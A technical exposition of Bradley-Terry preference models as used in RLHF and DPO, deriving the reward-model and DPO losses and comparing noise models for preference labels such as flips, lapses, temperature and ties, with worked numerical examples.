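# Label noise and deterministic labels in Bradley-Terry preference models

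## How pairwise labels become a reward model or a policy

Developers often train language models on human preferences by showing people a prompt with two candidate responses and asking which response is better. The recorded answer is a preference label. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Response $y$ explains the scattering of sunlight in two plain sentences, response $y'$ recites a formula, and the person picks $y$. The label records only that choice, not how much better $y$ seemed, whether the same person would choose the same way tomorrow, or whether the next person would agree. Datasets of such labels can be large. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained on an Anthropic collection of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and one label.

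Two methods turn these labels into a trained model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the language model directly on the labels. In their standard forms, both methods assume that people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model.

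### The Bradley-Terry model

Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward gap between two responses is $\Delta = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends on the gap alone:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$, also called the sigmoid, turns any gap into a number strictly between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.7$.

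| Reward gap Δ | Probability of preferring y | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 |

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recalls that the work grew out of sensory testing, where there is no instrument to measure taste and tasters tire quickly, so it helps to give them only a few samples at a time. The original formula gives each item a positive "worth" $w$ and sets the probability of choosing item $i$ over item $j$ to $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. Substituting $r = \log w$ gives the sigmoid above. Bradley credits the mathematician Ernst Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929.

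The assumption is strong. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, and each pair could have its own probability, but the Bradley-Terry model must reproduce them all from 99 free parameters. It does this by requiring score gaps to add up. If A beats B with a gap of 1 and B beats C with a gap of 1, then A must beat C with a gap of 2, which means winning 88% of the time. The model cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food and consumer tests well. When it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

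Randomness in a pairwise choice can come from the labeller's perception or from which labeller is asked. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) takes the first view and describes the Bradley-Terry model as a random utility model, in which the labeller perceives each response's reward plus a random disturbance and picks the response with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the choice probability is exactly $\sigma(\Delta)$. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) takes the second view, in which each person has a fixed opinion and the probability is the share of people who prefer $y$.

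A small example from 1952 shows the difference. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. The pooled result, 8 of 20, looks like mild indifference even though the judges disagreed. The formula is the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from a fitted probability whether it reflects indifference or disagreement. Recording errors add randomness from outside the model and need a separate noise model.

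### What the labels can and cannot fix about the reward

Adding the same constant $c$ to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every choice probability unchanged, because the constant cancels in the gap $(r(x,y)+c) - (r(x,y')+c)$. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and a reward of 1 on another are not comparable. Two reward functions that differ only by such constants are equivalent for preference learning, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that they also lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF. Practitioners often pick a convention, such as shifting the rewards to average zero, and their choice doesn't affect the choice probabilities or the optimal policy.

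Stretching the rewards is another matter. Doubling a gap of 1 moves the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the labels do carry information about the size of the gap, and they carry it in how often they conflict. Inverting the sigmoid makes this explicit:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $y$. If nine people in ten prefer $y$, the gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. The one dissenter matters as much to this calculation as the nine others do.

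### Fitting a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the default design, a linear layer reads the network's internal state at the last token of the response and outputs a single number. Training uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels most probable. With $y_w$ for the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ for the other, this amounts to minimising

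$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as length, politeness, and number of factual errors. The input to the regression is the difference between the two responses' features, and the outcome is the label. There is no intercept, because swapping the two responses has to turn a probability of $p$ into $1-p$. A neural reward model replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function and keeps the same loss.

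At a gap of $\Delta = 2.2$, the loss on one pair is 0.11 if the label agrees with the gap and 2.31 if it contradicts it. For a label in favour of $y$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$, so minimizing the loss on that label increases the gap. The size of the derivative is 0.5 at a gap of zero, 0.1 at 2.2 and 0.007 at 5. Because it never reaches zero, each such label continues to increase the gap, and only a label for the other response decreases it.

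With nine labels for $y$ and one for $y'$, the fit settles at $\Delta = \log 9$, where the nine labels push the gap up with a total force of $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ and the one label for $y'$ pushes it down with a force of $0.9$. More generally, when the reward model can set each gap separately, the loss is lowest where the predicted probability equals the observed frequency. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) expresses the same fact in terms of information, with minimising the logistic loss equivalent to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the labels' empirical distribution and the model's prediction. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

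In practice, the reward model cannot set the score gap for each pair of responses separately, because it shares parameters across all prompts and responses. Sharing parameters also lets it score responses that no labeller has seen. Lambert notes that developers most commonly train it for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

### From a reward to a policy

A policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. RLHF looks for the policy that solves

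$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Without that price the optimum would put all its probability on whichever response the reward model happens to score highest. The reward model has learned only from responses resembling those of the reference policy, so its scores become unreliable further away, and the penalty also preserves some variety in the output.

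The objective has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under $\pi$, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]
= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

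The denominator on the right is positive but does not sum to 1 over all responses. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Its probabilities are those of the reference policy, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled to sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

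The policy is hard to obtain even with the formula, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and estimating it takes a lot of compute. RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses the scores to adjust the model.

### Skipping the reward model

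DPO starts from the same formula and runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. It is a constant of exactly the kind that the Bradley-Terry model ignores, so subtracting the rewards of the two responses removes it:

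$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The bracket is the log-ratio gap, for which Azar and colleagues use the letter $h$. For any policy $\pi$,

$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

It measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and it is zero before training begins. At the RLHF optimum it equals $\Delta/\beta$. Substituting $\Delta = \beta h$ into the Bradley-Terry probability gives $\sigma(\beta h)$, and maximum likelihood then gives the DPO loss:

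$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta})\big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta h$ in place of the reward gap. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as a reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. They show that the change of variables loses no generality as long as the reference policy gives every response positive probability, because every class of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one function of this form.

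The loss depends on the policy only through $h$, so it can decrease without the preferred response becoming more probable. Lambert notes that DPO training often lowers the probability of both responses, but $h$ still rises because the rejected response's probability falls by more.

Azar and colleagues state that reinforcement learning with a reward model and DPO produce the same policy when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches the optimum of its loss. Lambert reports that reinforcement-learning methods perform slightly better in controlled comparisons. Developers have nonetheless used DPO or variants of it for many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, because it is much simpler to run.

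### One pair through both routes

Suppose the sky prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy produces the plain explanation $y$ with probability 0.2 and the formula $y'$ with probability 0.8. Ten people compare the two, and nine prefer $y$. Set $\beta = 1$.

In RLHF, the reward model learns a reward gap of $\log 9 \approx 2.20$, for example $r(y) = 2.20$ and $r(y') = 0$. Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r}$ gives $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$ for $y$ and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for $y'$. These sum to $Z = 2.6$, so the optimal policy produces $y$ with probability $1.8/2.6 \approx 0.69$.

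DPO trains the policy directly, without first fitting a reward model. Nine labels push $h$ up and one pushes it down, and they balance at $h = 2.20$, where $\sigma(h) = 0.9$. The odds of $y$ under the reference policy were 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Raising the log-odds by 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9, to 2.25, which is again a probability of 0.69. The implicit rewards are $\log(0.692/0.2) = 1.24$ for $y$ and $\log(0.308/0.8) = -0.96$ for $y'$. Both are lower than the reward model's 2.20 and 0 by $\log Z = 0.96$, so the difference between them is still 2.20.

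The same ten labels lead to very different policies under other values of $\beta$:

| KL coefficient β | Log-ratio gap h | Odds of y multiplied by | Probability of y after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 9 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 4.39 | 81 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 21.97 | 3.5 billion | all but 1 in 870 million |

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The last row looks absurd for two responses but less so for real text, where a log-probability difference of 22 spread over a 200-token response is about 0.11 per token.

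In the first row, nine people in ten prefer $y$ and training has gone perfectly, but the policy still produces $y'$ more often because the reference policy favoured it and the penalty is heavy. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues from this case that the derivation of DPO relies on an unstated assumption that the RLHF optimum favours the preferred response, and that the two methods have different objectives wherever it does not. The worked pair supports a narrower conclusion, since both routes give 0.43 at $\beta = 2$ and no step of the substitution required $y$ to be the likelier response. The paper's practical warning still holds, because the DPO loss can fall while the policy continues to favour the response that people liked less.

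### Two quantities that share a letter

Many papers add an inverse temperature $\alpha$ to the Bradley-Terry model. It multiplies the reward gap, so the probability becomes $\sigma(\alpha\Delta)$. The name comes from physics, where low temperature means little randomness. When $\alpha$ is large, labellers almost always choose the better response, even if the gap is small. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) writes this factor as $\beta$ and calls it a temperature.

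The inverse temperature describes the people who gave the labels, whereas the developer chooses the KL coefficient. The two are easy to confuse because each multiplies a gap inside a sigmoid, and because the KL coefficient is sometimes called a temperature. Rafailov and colleagues describe it that way in their published code, and *SP^2DPO* (2026) calls it a "temperature/inverse-temperature parameter". The notation also varies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* multiplies the penalty by $\beta^{-1}$, so a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty.

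Confusing the inverse temperature $\alpha$ with the KL coefficient $\beta$ reverses conclusions. If labellers choose according to $\sigma(\alpha\Delta)$, the optimal log-ratio gap is $h = \alpha\Delta/\beta$, so raising $\alpha$ moves the policy away from the reference policy, while raising $\beta$ keeps it closer. A reader can therefore interpret a theorem about "large $\beta$" only after checking which of the two quantities $\beta$ denotes there.

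$\alpha$ and the scale of the rewards cannot be determined separately from the labels, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. From here on, we follow the usual convention of setting $\alpha = 1$ unless stated otherwise, so rewards are in units of log-odds.

| Symbol | Meaning | Other notation in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Reward gap between the two responses in a pair | |
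| α | Inverse temperature, the factor on the reward gap | β in Gölz and colleagues |
| β | KL coefficient, the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy | τ in Azar and colleagues; β⁻¹ in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* |
| h | Log-ratio gap, equal to Δ/β at the optimum when α = 1 | a difference of two δ terms in Yang and colleagues |
| η | Flip rate, the probability that an error has reversed a recorded label | ε in several papers |

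The worked pair had ten labels, all matching what the person meant, and one disagreed with the rest. Real labels can differ from these in two ways. Some are mistakes, in which case the observed 90% reflects both the preference and the errors, and the gap of 2.20 is wrong by an amount that depends on the flip rate. Others never conflict, which is inevitable when each pair has only one label, and then no opposing label keeps $\Delta$ or $h$ from growing. What can we still learn about the reward from such labels, and how should training change in each case?

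## Choosing how to model label noise

A noise model gives the probability that a recorded label favours $y$ as a function of the reward gap $\Delta$. The choice of model affects the gap we infer from the same labels. In the worked pair, where nine people in ten preferred the plain explanation, the gap is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ if every label records what the person meant. If errors reverse 5% of labels, the gap is $\log 17 \approx 2.83$, and if errors reverse 10%, no finite gap would produce 90% agreement.

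### Four noise models

The temperature model is the Bradley-Terry model with an inverse temperature:

$$P(\text{label favours } y) = \sigma(\alpha\Delta).$$

All the randomness is in the choice itself, which is a coin toss at $\alpha = 0$ and becomes deterministic as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Researchers often use this model to simulate labellers. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) tunes $\alpha$ until about 95% of simulated answers agree with the reward. Tuning is necessary because $\alpha$ alone doesn't determine the error rate. The same $\alpha$ produces few wrong labels when the rewards in each pair are far apart and many when they are close.

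The constant-flip model ignores the size of the gap. The labeller knows which response is better, and an error reverses the label with probability $\eta$:

$$P(\text{label favours } y) = \begin{cases} 1-\eta & \text{if } \Delta > 0,\\ \eta & \text{if } \Delta < 0.\end{cases}$$

If $v$ of $m$ labels contradict a proposed ordering, the likelihood of the labels under that ordering is $\eta^{v}(1-\eta)^{m-v}$. The rewards affect this likelihood only through $v$. For $\eta$ below one half, maximum likelihood therefore picks the ordering with the fewest contradictions and does not determine the sizes of the reward gaps. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, derive this rule, known as the minimum violations ranking, as a limiting case of a more general model.

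The Bradley-Terry model with flips has two stages. The labeller first chooses $y$ with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, and an error then reverses the choice with probability $\eta$. A recorded label for $y$ is either an intended $y$ that survived or an intended $y'$ that flipped:

$$P(\text{label favours } y) = (1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

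*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced this form to rank items from paid online workers' answers, and *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to analyse DPO. Setting $\eta = 0$ gives the plain Bradley-Terry model, in which labels are still random. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Jiao and Lin, 2016) makes this explicit for "fully reliable" workers, who consider each pair carefully but whose answers still conflict when the pair is ambiguous.

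In the lapse model, the rater ignores the responses with probability $\lambda$ and picks one at random, and otherwise follows Bradley-Terry:

$$P(\text{label favours } y) = \frac{\lambda}{2} + (1-\lambda)\,\sigma(\Delta).$$

Substituting $\eta = \lambda/2$ turns the lapse formula $(1-\lambda)\sigma(\Delta) + \lambda/2$ into $\eta + (1-2\eta)\sigma(\Delta)$, so a lapse rate of $\lambda$ and a flip rate of $\lambda/2$ give the same choice probabilities. The flip rate is half the lapse rate because half of all random answers match the answer the rater would have given. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, a flip rate of 5%, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better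 predict language model preferences*, use the same formula for choices made by language models, which sometimes decline to choose or say they are picking at random.

| Model | Probability that the label favours y | Labels become deterministic when | Wrong labels at a very large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | σ(αΔ) | α → ∞ | none |
| Constant flip | 1−η or η, by the sign of Δ | η = 0 | η |
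| Bradley-Terry with flips | η + (1−2η)σ(Δ) | η = 0 and the gaps grow without limit | η |
| Lapse | λ/2 + (1−λ)σ(Δ) | λ = 0 and the gaps grow without limit | λ/2 |

Labels are also deterministic at $\eta = 1$ under the same conditions, but they are all wrong. In the temperature model, each item in an exact tie ($\Delta = 0$) is still preferred with probability 1/2, however large $\alpha$ becomes.

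One procedure can generate all of these labels. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning in simulated robotics, draws an answer from $\sigma(\alpha\Delta)$ and then reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\alpha \to \infty$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the simulated teacher is perfect. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, it follows Bradley-Terry, and with $\alpha \to \infty$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it follows the constant-flip model. The two learning algorithms tested did fairly well with correct labels and often did poorly with either kind of label error.

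An "error" in the constant-flip model is a label that contradicts the true order of the rewards, whereas in the Bradley-Terry model with flips it is a label that contradicts the labeller's own choice, which may itself contradict the true order. At a reward gap of 1 and a flip rate of 5%, 29% of labels favour the worse response, although only 5% contradict the labeller's choice. A "20% noise rate" in a paper could measure either kind of error, so readers need to check which one it is.

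All four formulas also treat the two responses symmetrically, but raters might make more errors when the better response comes second. Liang and colleagues argue that this asymmetry makes no difference for pairs, because swapping the responses swaps the correct label. The argument works when the order of presentation is random and the analyst ignores it. For example, if errors reverse 10% of labels that should favour the first response and 30% of those that should favour the second, shuffled pairs have a flip rate of 20%. The argument fails if better responses tend to appear in one position.

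### Why one half is special

Subtracting one half from both sides of the flip formula gives

$$P(\text{label favours } y) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\right).$$

The bracketed term on the right is the signal, which measures how far the labeller's choices are from a coin toss. Flips multiply it by $1-2\eta$. For a pair on which the labeller prefers $y$ 90% of the time, this has the following effect:

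| Flip rate η | Factor 1−2η | Labels favouring y | Gap inferred if one ignores the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.42 | −0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.18 | −1.52 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.10 | −2.20 |

At $\eta = 1/2$ the factor is zero, so the probability is one half whatever the responses are, and the labels are statistically independent of the responses. Any set of $n$ labels then has likelihood $2^{-n}$ under every reward function, so neither more data nor later processing can help distinguish one reward function from another.

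Labels with a flip rate above one half are informative if the analyst knows to reverse them, so a rater with a flip rate of 0.9 is as useful as one with a flip rate of 0.1. Chen, Bennett and colleagues use this to separate spammers, who answer at random to collect their pay, from raters who nearly always choose the wrong item because they are malicious or have misread the instructions. Spammers' labels drop out of the likelihood, while labels from consistently wrong raters count fully once reversed. They write $\eta$ for the probability that a rater is right, which is one minus the flip rate used here.

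Experiments with language models are consistent with this account. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that training on preferences still gave a win rate above one half at a noise rate of 45%, but not at 50%, where it fell below one half. Ten more points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 40%. The factor $1-2\eta$ falls linearly with the noise rate, so each added point of noise removes a larger share of the remaining signal. Moving from 0 to 5% noise removes a tenth of the signal, while moving from 40% to 45% removes half of what is left.

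The factor $1-2\eta$ also appears when labels record whether two items belong to the same class. *RoLNiP* (Maheshwara and Manwani, 2023) proves that if a loss's values on the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, flipping labels with probability $\eta$ multiplies the average loss by $1-2\eta$ and adds a constant. The best classifier therefore stays the same as long as $\eta < 1/2$. The logistic loss lacks this property, so training with it on flipped preference labels needs a correction.

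### Which side of one half

Labels alone cannot show whether $\eta$ lies above or below one half. Suppose the true flip rate is $\eta$ and the true reward is $r$. Replace them with $1-\eta$ and $-r$, which changes the sign of every gap. The probability that a label favours $y$ becomes

$$(1-\eta) + \big(1-2(1-\eta)\big)\,\sigma(-\Delta) = (1-\eta) - (1-2\eta)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta),$$

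which is the original probability. The two explanations match on every pair and therefore on every possible dataset. In one of them people mostly label correctly and prefer clear explanations. In the other they mostly label incorrectly and prefer obscure ones. Unlimited data would not decide between them.

With several raters, the same replacement works if it changes every rater's flip rate at once. Comparing raters can therefore show that two of them disagree systematically, but not which one is reversed.

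The labels alone cannot show whether the flip rate is below one half, so this has to be established some other way. Most papers assume it. Liang and colleagues, for example, require $\eta < 1/2$. The lapse model guarantees a flip rate of at most one half, because its lapse rate is at most 1. Chen, Bennett and colleagues start their fitting algorithm from the assumption that every rater is perfect, and advise this whenever raters are on average better than spammers. The starting point matters because their likelihood has several local maxima. If bad raters might be in the majority, they suggest first scoring each rater on a few "gold" pairs that experts have already answered. For preferences over chatbot responses, a handful of pairs with an undisputed answer, such as a correct reply against an empty one, would serve the same purpose.

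### Separating flips from temperature

The labels on a single pair cannot determine $\eta$, even if it is known to be below one half. If 90% of labels favour $y$, any flip rate from 0 to 0.1 fits exactly with a suitable gap. At $\eta = 0.05$, the labeller's own probability is $(0.90 - 0.05)/0.90 = 0.944$, which gives the gap of 2.83 from the start of this section. At $\eta = 0.1$, the probability is exactly 1.

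The flip rate $\eta$ can be recovered because gaps must add up across pairs. In the earlier example, where A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, plain Bradley-Terry gives preference rates of 0.73 for each adjacent pair and 0.88 for A against C. An analyst who wrongly assumes a flip rate of 0.1 infers a gap of 1.32 for each adjacent pair and 3.71 for A against C, but the two adjacent gaps sum to only 2.64. With enough labels, this mismatch rules out the wrong flip rate. The check isn't available if the model can set every gap separately.

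How well the check works depends on the spread of the gaps. Combine an inverse temperature with flips, so that the probability is $\eta + (1-2\eta)\sigma(\alpha\Delta)$. For very large gaps the sigmoid is close to 1 and the probability approaches a ceiling of $1-\eta$. If raters choose the better response on obvious pairs only 93% of the time, the flip rate is about 7%. For small gaps,

$$\eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(\alpha\Delta) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,(1-2\eta)\,\alpha\,\Delta,$$

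and only the product $(1-2\eta)\alpha$ matters. Careful raters with a low inverse temperature look like decisive raters who make many slips. The table compares two settings in which the product is 1.

| Reward gap Δ | No flips, α = 1 | Flip rate 0.2, α = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.618 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.779 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.800 |

Jerdee and Newman ran into this problem when they fitted the combined model, with lapse rate $\alpha$ and inverse temperature $\beta$, to 15 sets of contests, from Scrabble tournaments to dominance fights among captive mice. Players in sports and games tend to be evenly matched, and the fits to those contests were consistent with a lapse rate of zero. Many of the animal hierarchies are steep, so most contests are lopsided, and the fits gave clear evidence that weaker animals sometimes win however much weaker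 they are.

Preference data for language models probably resembles the sports data more than the mouse data. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, cite an analysis of Anthropic's dialogue dataset in which the reward gap, averaged over ten reward models, was between −0.6 and 2.94 for 83.6% of pairs. Even at a gap of 2.94, Bradley-Terry raters choose the worse response 5% of the time without any label flips, so a flip rate of a few per cent is hard to detect. Adding some deliberately easy pairs would make it easier to estimate $\eta$ from a fitted curve.

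### Raters who differ

When the dataset records who gave each label, each rater can have a separate noise parameter. For rater $k$, this can be a flip rate $\eta_k$, as in the model of Chen, Bennett and colleagues, or an inverse temperature $\alpha_k$, often called the rater's precision. Both are still standard. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes methods of each type among its baselines, and *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds a Bayesian version of the Bradley-Terry model with an explicit measure of rater quality.

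A rater modeled with low precision struggles with close pairs but still gets very obvious ones right, while a rater modeled with a high flip rate also gets obvious pairs wrong, as someone who clicks without reading would. A positive precision also cannot describe a rater who is consistently wrong. Chen, Bennett and colleagues cite this as their reason for preferring flip rates to an earlier model with a variance for each rater.

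Without rater identities, the flip model still holds for the pooled labels if raters receive pairs at random, because the formula is linear in $\eta$ and the average flip rate replaces the individual rates. For example, if 10% of raters answer at random and the rest never flip a label, the pool has a flip rate of 5%, as in the lapse model. However, the analyst can no longer give better raters more weight. If half the raters are always right and the other half always reversed, the pooled labels have a flip rate of one half and carry no information, although either half's labels alone would be fully informative.

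### Constant, bounded and Tsybakov noise

Theorems about learning from noisy labels usually start from a condition on the chance that a label contradicts the true order. Write $e$ for that chance on a given pair. Under Bradley-Terry with flips it is

$$e = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,\sigma(-|\Delta|).$$

Three conditions are common:

- Constant noise, or random classification noise: $e$ has the same value below one half on every pair. This is the constant-flip model.
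- Bounded noise, or Massart noise: $e$ may vary from pair to pair, but never exceeds some fixed limit $\eta_{\max} < 1/2$.
- Tsybakov noise: $e$ may come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a limited share of pairs. For constants $A, \kappa > 0$ and every $t$ between 0 and one half, $\Pr\big[e \ge \tfrac12 - t\big] \le A\,t^{\kappa}$.

Bradley-Terry noise is not bounded in this sense, even when $\eta = 0$. For small gaps $\sigma(-|\Delta|) \approx \tfrac12 - |\Delta|/4$, so a gap of 0.4 gives an error chance of 0.40, a gap of 0.04 gives 0.49, and a gap of 0.004 gives 0.499. For any limit below one half, a close enough pair has an error chance above it. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that the same holds for every model in which the choice probability varies continuously with the gap around zero, including the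 Thurstone model, which uses a Gaussian curve instead of a logistic one. A theorem that assumes bounded noise therefore applies to Bradley-Terry labels only if every pair in the dataset has a gap of at least some minimum size.

The Tsybakov condition is easier to meet. With $\eta = 0$, an error chance above $\tfrac12 - t$ requires a gap smaller than about $4t$. If the probability density of gaps is bounded near zero, so near-ties are not unusually common, the share of such pairs is at most proportional to $t$, and the condition holds with $\kappa = 1$. Flips widen the range of affected gaps to about $4t/(1-2\eta)$, which raises the constant $A$ but doesn't change $\kappa$. The condition fails if a fixed fraction of pairs are exact ties, which can happen when a model produces two nearly identical responses to the same prompt. The distinction matters mainly for sample size, since Ge and colleagues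 find that learning to predict preferences efficiently can be impossible when near-ties are unrestricted, but is possible under Tsybakov noise on well-behaved data.

### Ties

Many datasets force a choice, but some let raters say that two responses are equally good. Christiano and colleagues recorded such an answer as half a vote for each option and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare. The half-vote is still in use. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) includes it in its formulation, although the paper simulates its labels from Bradley-Terry, which never produces a tie.

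A model with explicit ties has existed since 1967, when P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended Bradley-Terry with a parameter $\theta \ge 1$:

$$P(y \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\Delta - \log\theta), \qquad P(y' \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-\Delta - \log\theta),$$

with the remaining probability going to a tie. The rater declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds $\log\theta$. At $\theta = 2$, two equally good responses tie a third of the time.

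Liu and colleagues show that if raters follow this model but must choose at random whenever they see a tie, the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit underestimates every gap. At $\theta = 2$, it estimates a true gap of 2.20 as 2.02. The error never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.22 here, but small gaps shrink by about a ninth. Counting ties as half-votes has the same effect, because the expected loss on a half-vote equals the expected loss on a random choice. Discarding ties overestimates the gap of 2.20 as 2.74, and only a model that includes ties recovers the correct size.

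Unlike lapses, which can happen on any pair and lower the ceiling to $1-\lambda/2$, tie-related coin tosses cluster on close pairs and leave the ceiling at 1.

### Which model to use

The constant-flip model may be enough if only the order of the responses matters. Jerdee and Newman hid 20% of the contests in each dataset and predicted them from the rest. The minimum violations ranking picked the winner about as often as their combined model, and sometimes more often. Its probabilities were much less accurate, except for hyenas, whose hierarchy is so steep that the two models nearly coincide. RLHF and DPO also need the sizes of the reward gaps, because the optimal policy depends on $e^{r/\beta}$, and the constant-flip model doesn't provide them.

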